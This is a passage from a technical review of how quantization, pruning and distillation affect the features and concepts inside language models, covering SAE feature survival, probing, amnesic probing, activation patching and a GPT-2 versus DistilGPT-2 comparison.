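| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7 | 5.9 | +71.2% | 38.0 | 12.6 |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4 | 54.7 | +371.1% | 14.5 | 37.7 |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its features degraded. When Duan gave the model more context for each prediction, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, by 3.5%, although only 51.3% of the features survived.

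That improvement is weak evidence for a general conclusion, because Gemma performed unexpectedly badly before quantization. Its perplexity was 458, or 46 with more context, while the far smaller Pythia-70M scored 68. The two models use different tokens, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Gemma's score of 458 still suggests that something in the set-up was hurting it. On Pythia, perplexity rose at every step, but a rise of only 2.3% at 7 bits went with degradation in 13.7% of the features.

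The survival figures also depend on Duan's choice of cutoff. On Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.80, 62% with 0.90 and 44% with 0.95. On Gemma at 6 bits, the median correlation was 0.903, almost exactly at Duan's cutoff of 0.90, so a slightly different cutoff would change the share of surviving features a lot. None of Gemma's features fell below 0.5, which suggests that quantization degraded features without destroying any at the precisions where perplexity held up.

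Feature survival also depends on the layer. At layer 2 of Pythia, 99.95% of features survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 62% at layer 4, probably because rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer.

Duan rounded each weight to the nearest allowed value, whereas methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the values more carefully. This raised the perplexity of his 4-bit Gemma by 46%, while the 4-bit Llama that von Rad and colleagues tested did almost as well as the original on MMLU. The bottom rows of the table are therefore weak evidence about the 4-bit models that developers deploy.

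### Weak features and rare features

The features that suffered most were those that never fire strongly. On Gemma at 6 bits, only 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. A simple model explains why. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature's activation, the correlation with the original is

c = 1 / √(1 + (noise SD / signal SD)²)

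where SD is the standard deviation. The correlation stays above 0.9 as long as the noise is less than about 48% as large as the signal, so the same amount of noise barely affects a strong feature and swamps a weak one. This would also explain why Duan found that quantization and magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, affected largely the same features.

In Duan's data, features that fired more often were less likely to survive, the opposite of what most people would expect. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, had already reported this pattern for pruning. They trained new SAEs on pruned versions of three small models and counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature of the original model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0%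 of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth.

This result may be partly an artefact. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting weights, only 1.1–3.9% of the features matched. When they compared original and pruned models, they used the same random seed for both SAEs, and 50–80% of the features matched at light pruning. They take the gap as proof that the match rates reflect pruning. But two SAEs that start from the same weights may end up with similar features because training didn't move them far, and rare features get the fewest training updates. This suspicion is hard to dismiss because 65% of the rarest features counted as survivors after the pruning method Wanda removed half of Gemma 3's weights, even though perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020 and the model was no longer usable. Repeating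 the comparison with different seeds for the two SAEs would show how much of the pattern is real.

Duan's result avoids this problem because he used one SAE throughout. But he counted only features that fire on more than one token in 1,000. This excludes 56% of the features in Gemma's SAE and 83% in Pythia's, including the very rare ones that matter most to the argument about fine-grained concepts.

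The findings on rarity also seem to conflict with the minimum-width bound. Sarkar and Deka define importance as a feature's average squared activation, so a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 is unimportant even if it fires strongly, and a narrow student should drop it early. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because quantization and Wanda keep the network's width and alter trained weights, whereas a narrow student has to relearn everything in fewer dimensions. But evidence about which features quantization damages can't be used as evidence about distillation.

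### Features of distilled models

Most direct evidence about distilled language models comes from crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several models at once. A crosscoder learns one shared list of features and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in one model, the feature seems to belong only to the others.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) used a crosscoder to compare Qwen models with versions DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from its R1 model. The two versions shared most features equally. Some features appeared only after distillation, including one for noticing a mistake, which often fired on the word "wait", and one for checking a calculation. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so the comparison shows what a teacher's text can add to a model, but not what a smaller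 student loses.

Even the additions are uncertain, because Baek and Tegmark's training loss penalizes the length of each direction. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty can shrink a direction to zero in a model that does have the feature.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, avoided that penalty and included the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Their student was 1,536 wide, and two of its three teachers were 3,584 wide. Training gave the student no new features, and the firing rates of between 98.2% and 99.6% of its frequently used features changed by less than 20%. The two wide teachers had only 42 and 30 features that were mainly their own, and the student acquired none of them.

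Those numbers are small for teachers more than twice as wide as the student. By the minimum-width formula, the student should have room for only 43% as many features. However, a crosscoder can learn only a limited number of features, and one that helps reconstruct several models is more useful to it than one that helps reconstruct only the teacher. It could therefore miss many fine features that only the teacher has. The student was also an existing model with its own training, so the features it shares with these teachers may not have come from them.

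In image classifiers, a student's lack of rare features can be a sign that it has imitated its teacher well. *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compared small networks trained with and without a large teacher. The networks trained with the teacher used fewer rare features, with about 60 features per image instead of 71, but the teacher itself used only 59. They also shared 170 features with the teacher, while the other networks shared 96. But the method covers only the 50 directions of greatest variance in each network, so it can't detect the loss of a weak feature.

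### Coarse probes or a strict dictionary

Two explanations could reconcile stable probe scores with large losses of SAE features. Probes for broad concepts may be too coarse to detect the damage, or harmless changes may look like damage when measured with a fixed SAE.

There is a strong case that probes for broad concepts can miss the loss of fine-grained features. A probe for French can combine hundreds of features, and averaging over a text removes much of the remaining noise. If rounding adds independent noise to every token, averaging over 300 tokens makes the noise about 17 times smaller and leaves the average difference between French and other texts unchanged. Such a probe could stay accurate even if most individual features became unreliable on individual tokens. The frozen monitors that barely changed under quantization also tested broad concepts, so their results don't show whether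 fine-grained features survive.

The objection that a fixed SAE can exaggerate feature loss is also reasonable. Many SAEs, including those Duan used for Gemma, set a feature's activation to 0 unless its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 2 and quantization lowers the input from 2.1 to 1.9, the activation falls from 2.1 to 0, although the hidden state has hardly changed. A refit linear probe could still detect the feature.

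Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, offer some support for this second reading. After they pruned half the weights that Wanda targets in Gemma-2-2B, the original SAE still explained 86.7% of the variance in the main hidden states, almost as much as an SAE retrained on the pruned model (88.3%). The gap was wider for the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, at 63.1% against 75.0%.

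Explained variance is a poor guide to fine features because a few strong directions dominate it. Borobia and colleagues found that a published SAE explained 97.6% of the variance even on the pruned Gemma 3 with a perplexity of 34,020. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) showed that two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can preserve different linear probes.

The six Pythia probes are too coarse to support any conclusion about fine features, and Duan's survival rates probably overstate what quantized models lose, at least at 6 bits and above. A refit probe could settle by how much. The experimenter would label each token by whether an SAE feature fires on it in the original model, then train a linear probe to predict those labels from the compressed model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds on a "degraded" feature, the information is still there and the fixed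 SAE was too strict a test. If it fails even with plenty of data, and a probe on the original model succeeds, compression has removed the feature or made it much harder to read. The same test would work on a narrow student, where a fixed SAE can't be applied.

### Concepts for a more discriminating test

Behavioural tests of compressed models indicate where to look for losses. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression disproportionately harmed performance on rare examples, knowledge-intensive tasks, long contexts and lower-resource languages. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that coarse, short-range and superficial abilities survived better than fine-grained and context-dependent ones. Factors other than rarity also matter, since von Rad and colleagues found that pruning harmed reasoning far more than knowledge.

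A useful set of probes would keep one or two broad concepts, such as French, as a check that the method works, and add concepts like these:

- *Who did what to whom.* "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a word count can't tell them apart.
- *The sense of an ambiguous word*, such as whether "bank" refers to money or a river, with the probe reading the hidden state of that word alone.
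- *The meaning of rare words.* *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. A probe could test whether such a word names a tool, an animal or an illness, using words that were absent from its training set.
- *Distinctions within a broad topic*, such as whether a clause in a contract permits something or requires it.
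- *Information from much earlier in the text*, such as which person a pronoun refers to several paragraphs later.
- *The same concepts in a lower-resource language*, such as Swahili.
- *The original model's own SAE features*, sampled from weak to strong and from rare to common, with labels made as described above.

The last group would also test the minimum-width bound directly. For a student of width 128, the formula gives a cutoff at the 3,446th most important feature, so probes should succeed for features ranked around 1,000 and fail for those ranked around 10,000. If accuracy declined gradually down the ranking, blurring would be the better explanation.

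These probes need far more data than 800 test texts. Measuring a change in accuracy to within one percentage point, when accuracy is around 85%, takes about 10,000 test examples for each model. A balanced test set of that size needs 5,000 positive examples. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 gives 100 positive examples per million tokens, so the test set would require about 50 million tokens of text.

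## Whether a concept that survives is still used

Even a probe that passes every check so far shows only that a concept can be read from a compressed model's hidden states. The model's later layers may not use it. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for whether a sentence's subject is plural and one for whether the text is French, and the output layer gives the second number a weight of zero. A probe could identify French text perfectly, yet setting that number to zero would not change the model's outputs.

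Networks can carry concepts that their task doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so information about tense couldn't help. A probe for tense still scored 82.8% on one of these networks, compared with 82.9% on the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the score came from pretrained word vectors. When they started a network of this design from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Compressed models that inherit word vectors could carry unused concepts in the same way.

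To find out whether a model uses a concept, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see whether the outputs change too.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made this change in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting the concept. They repeatedly removed a classifier's directions, as Nikoulina and colleagues did with BERT. Removing a single direction w of length 1 from a hidden state h gives h′ = h − (wᵀh)w. They then passed the altered hidden states through the rest of the model and compared the damage to its predictions with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions.

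They applied this to BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
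| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but deleting that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting the property hurt predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-start result is enough to show that a concept a probe can detect may have no effect on the model's output.

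The large drops are harder to interpret because BERT's hidden state has 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30 for everything else. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and found that deleting random directions did more damage than deleting grammatical relations, leaving word accuracy at 4.7% rather than 8.7%. The same happened for fine part of speech. They then tried Mean Projection, which deletes only one direction per label, based on the average hidden state for that label. Accuracy fell to 79.5% for grammatical relations and 65.4% for fine part of speech, while deleting as many random directions left it at about 94%. BERT's output layer seems to use both properties, but much less than it appeared to in the original experiment.

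Deletion can also remove features that merely correlate with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that a probing classifier will usually rely partly on such features, so deleting its directions deletes them too. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for most properties, but it often rose above the original 94%. The labels were therefore giving the model extra help, so the recovery doesn't prove that the deletion removed only the concept.

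If deleting a concept from a layer does no damage, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may have used the concept at an earlier layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and deleted information about where phrases start from one layer at a time, the effects were largest at layers 5 and 7. Later layers can also rebuild a deleted concept. When the word was visible, deleting coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points.

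### Concepts and the training loss

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues examined the gap between readability and use during training. At 19 points in the training of two Pythia models, they computed the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to each hidden state. This gradient shows which small changes to the hidden state would affect the loss most. They measured what share of the gradient's squared length lay along the directions used by a concept's probe.

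If a probe uses 10 directions out of 1,000, 10 random directions would capture about 1% of the gradient. If the probe's directions capture 4%, that is four times as much, or 2 on their base-2 logarithmic scale. Subtracting the corresponding figure for a control task gives what they call Concept Energy.

Concept Energy reached its first peak before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger. But the point by which half the total energy had accumulated came before that rise for only four concepts in each model.

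Comparing probe results with the model's behaviour is more useful for judging whether a concept is used. In the smaller model, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, but the model's choice between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,400. The model's predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 and then moved away, but a probe could still read word frequency from the hidden states. A probe can therefore read a concept before it has much visible effect on behaviour and after its influence has declined. Wang and colleagues warn against treating Concept Energy as evidence of use, since it measures only where the loss is sensitive.

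### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a hidden state with values from another input instead of deleting them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with prompts about landmarks:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its hidden states.
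3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but at one layer and token, overwrite the hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other layers, tokens or parts of the model, such as single attention heads.

Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the patch changes little except the landmark. The choice of prompts determines which concept the experiment tests.

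What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Putting a hidden state from a working prompt into a corrupted prompt tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted state into the working prompt tests whether the original state was necessary. If either of two heads can supply the answer, restoring one is enough, but breaking one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one is not enough, but breaking one loses the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, neither effect limits the size of the other.

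Some models have backup heads that become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Removing a head that normally contributes 3 units to a logit would then lower the logit by only 0.9 units. This can distort a comparison between teacher and student, because removing the same head would do more damage in a student that has lost the backup, even if both models relied on the head equally.

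*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and measures the output, so a comparison of the original and compressed models should use the same prompts and the same measure for both.

### Two computations in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

In October 2026, Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student with the same width of 768, in *What Survives Distillation?*. They chose two tasks whose computation earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2's attention heads.

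The indirect-object task uses sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the next word should be "Anna". GPT-2 gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one in 94.8% of cases, but DistilGPT-2 did so in only 35.2%. Guessing would get 50%, so DistilGPT-2's errors were systematic. The wrong name appears twice in each prompt, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that DistilGPT-2 favours repeated names.

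The greater-than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. GPT-2, the teacher, gave valid endings a total probability of 0.855, and DistilGPT-2, the student, gave them 0.750. The study divides the second figure by the first and reports that the student kept 87.7% of the teacher's performance. In GPT-2, an attention head in layer 9 compares the years. A head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 has almost the same attention pattern (an average correlation of 0.945), and Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved the layer 9 head there.

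They didn't patch the layer-4 head, so the evidence that it does the same job is indirect. The head also may not have moved from layer 9 to layer 4 during training. DistilGPT-2 started with copies of about every other layer of GPT-2, and both heads are head number 1 in their layers. The simplest explanation is that DistilGPT-2's layer 4 began as a copy of GPT-2's layer 9.

Only one computation survived distillation. Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a computation survives if it fits into the student's six layers, but survival may instead depend on which of the teacher's layers the developers copied. Repeating the distillation with a different selection of layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

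### CKA and matching layers

Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the models' hidden states with CKA, the similarity score that Han also used. To compute it, take n texts, and let K_ij be the dot product of the hidden states for texts i and j in one model, after subtracting the average hidden state. Let L_ij be the same quantity in the other model. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where each sum covers all pairs of texts. CKA is 1 if both models give every pair the same similarity, up to a common scale factor, and near 0 if their similarities are unrelated. (The study used a version that corrects for bias in small samples.)

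Before computing CKA, the experimenter has to decide which layers to compare. With layers numbered from 0, DistilGPT-2's last layer (layer 5) had a CKA of only 0.31 with GPT-2's layer 5, but 0.79 with GPT-2's last layer (layer 11). When the student has fewer layers than the teacher, pairing layers by relative depth generally makes more sense than pairing them by number. For these two models, student layer d is paired with teacher layer 11d/5, rounded to the nearest whole number, so student layers 0 to 5 correspond to teacher layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11.

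Pairing layers by index can mislead a probing experiment in the same way. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, trained linear probes on the same two models to read numbers from a counting sequence. The probe was perfect at the student's layer 4 and at the teacher's layer 9, which is the corresponding layer by relative depth. It did poorly at the teacher's layer 4, so pairing by index would wrongly suggest that distillation had added the concept.

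Even when layers are matched sensibly, high CKA doesn't show that a student performs the same computations as its teacher. In Faumi and Sumanathilaka's study, CKA averaged 0.92 across matched layers, although the student had lost the indirect-object task. They calculated CKA from children's stories, averaging the hidden states over each text. The indirect-object task depends on a few tokens in an unusual kind of sentence, so an average over ordinary text could hardly detect its loss.

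The study presents its results as evidence that general measures such as perplexity can fail to reveal the loss of a computation. But the student's perplexity was 52% higher than the teacher's on the stories and 49% higher on Wikipedia text, so the student was a noticeably worse model overall. The results therefore don't refute the view that a compressed model that performs well keeps its concepts.

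Their patching results for the indirect-object task are also weak evidence about where the failure occurred. They chose which student heads to patch by matching the teacher's layer and head numbers, but their CKA results show that layers with the same number don't correspond.

### What a probe would have to show

Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't train any concept probes, so it's unclear whether the student lost the indirect object from its hidden states or kept it without using it. A probe could help settle this by predicting, from the hidden state of the final "to", which person should receive the object, using a fixed pair of names in both orders and both roles.

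The probe's accuracy would have to be clearly above 65%. The student picks the wrong name 65% of the time, and its preference between two fixed names is roughly a linear function of the last hidden state. A probe could therefore reach 65% accuracy just by reversing the student's answer.

If the probe scored 95% at the final token, the student's hidden states would contain the correct answer, but the student would not be using it. If the probe failed there but another probe at the second "Tom" could detect that the name was repeated, the student would have kept an earlier part of the computation without carrying the result to the final token. Success would also need to hold for names absent from the probe's training set, tested with a separate probe that reads the person's role rather than a particular name.

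### Students that merge and discard components

Haskins and Adams studied how DistilGPT-2, the student, continues a sequence of numbers with distracting words between them. The student kept heads that detect the numbers, move them to the final token and compute the next one. The teacher's feed-forward blocks in layers 9 and 10 seemed to have merged into one block in the student's layer 4. A teacher head that detects repeated items had no counterpart in the student. Their probes suggest that this head mainly encodes the previous number, so naming it for repeated items may be misleading.

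They then disabled one head at a time and measured how much the logit difference fell, which is the correct token's logit minus a wrong token's logit. The last two columns show their percentages converted into logits, using the models' starting logit differences of 6.11 and 3.75.

| Job of the disabled head | Fall in teacher | Fall in student | Teacher, in logits | Student, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
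| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Moving them to the final token | 42% | 73% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Computing the next number | 35% | 78% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Haskins and Adams conclude that students rely more heavily on fewer components. The percentages exaggerate this because the student's logit difference was smaller to begin with. Disabling the head that moves the numbers reduced the difference by almost the same number of logits in both models. But they found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and a Minitron student with half as many layers, where the student did at least as well as the teacher on the task. Disabling any one of eight components reduced the student's logit difference by 20% or more, compared with two components in the teacher. Poor overall performance can't explain that result, although the loss of backup components could.

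The best probe for the next number scored 94.3% on GPT-2 and 77.6% on DistilGPT-2, yet DistilGPT-2's performance fell more when Haskins and Adams disabled the head that computes that number. A concept can therefore become harder for a probe to detect while the model comes to depend more on the component that computes it, and the probe score alone would not reveal that greater dependence.

### Why an unused concept can still matter

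Defenders of probes can reply that probes are meant to measure what information is available, which is often what a developer needs to know. A monitor for harmful requests works if it can detect from the hidden states that a request is harmful, whether or not the model acts on that information, and it may be most useful when the model doesn't. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one, on a task where guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

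Information that a model does not use can also help train another model. Brown and Russell's student models, for example, learned from a probe that answered algebra questions more accurately than the teacher model did.

This is a good defence of probes as monitors, but there are other reasons to test a compressed model. Someone who wants to explain the model's decisions, or change them by editing a concept, needs the model to use that concept. Whether the model uses a concept may also affect whether it survives further compression. In the bird experiment, students trained with KL lost a concept that wasn't needed to name the species, and a language model may similarly lose a concept it doesn't use.

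### Testing use in both teacher and student

A probe's direction is an obvious choice for an intervention, but it may not be the direction that the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why for linear regression. Along each principal direction of the hidden states, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the concept, σ² is its variance, λ is the penalty on large weights and n is the number of examples. Suppose a direction that the model uses has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. Another has a variance of only 0.000001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.00001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points mostly along the useless direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.0001.

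One experiment tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the direction a probe finds for people's birth years. It patched one person's value along that direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. An unpenalized probe fitted the birth years best, but patching along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no patching. The best penalized probe reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained specifically for the intervention. The penalty that gives the best probe score may therefore be a poor choice for testing whether the model uses a concept. For a yes-or-no concept, a very large penalty makes the probe's direction approach the difference between the two class averages, which is the direction that Mean Projection deletes.

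A direction that affects behaviour can still include parts that matter little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B into SAE features. On held-out statements, deleting features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to changed 12.2% of the answers. Deleting an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%, and deleting random features changed 1.0%.

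A paired test could work as follows:

1. Match the layers by relative depth, then check neighbouring layers on a separate set of prompts.
2. Refit a probe on each model and calculate the retained fraction.
3. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept and should have different answers, and use the same pairs for both models.
4. In each model, patch the whole hidden state from one prompt into the other. If the answer doesn't change, choose another layer or token.
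5. Patch only the part along the concept's direction v, a vector of length 1. The new hidden state is h + (vᵀh_source − vᵀh)v. Choose v separately for each model by how well patching along it works on prompts outside the test set.
6. Repeat with random directions.

The fourth step is a positive control. Without one, a null result may mean only that the intervention failed. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers tried to push a model towards a different answer along a probe's gradient. None of 400 answers changed in their preliminary check, so they treated the experiment as uninterpretable rather than as evidence that the model ignored the information.

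Because the two models' logits may have different scales, the effect of each concept patch should be measured as a fraction of the whole-state patch's effect in the same model. If the whole-state patch moves the teacher's logit difference by 6 and the concept patch moves it by 3, the concept patch has 50% of the full effect. If the student's figures are 4 and 0.4, the concept patch has only 10% of the full effect there. If the refit probe's retained fraction is also 0.95, the concept is still readable in the student, but its direction influences the answer much less than in the teacher. If the probe fails but the whole-state patch still works, the student must carry the distinction between the prompts in some other form.
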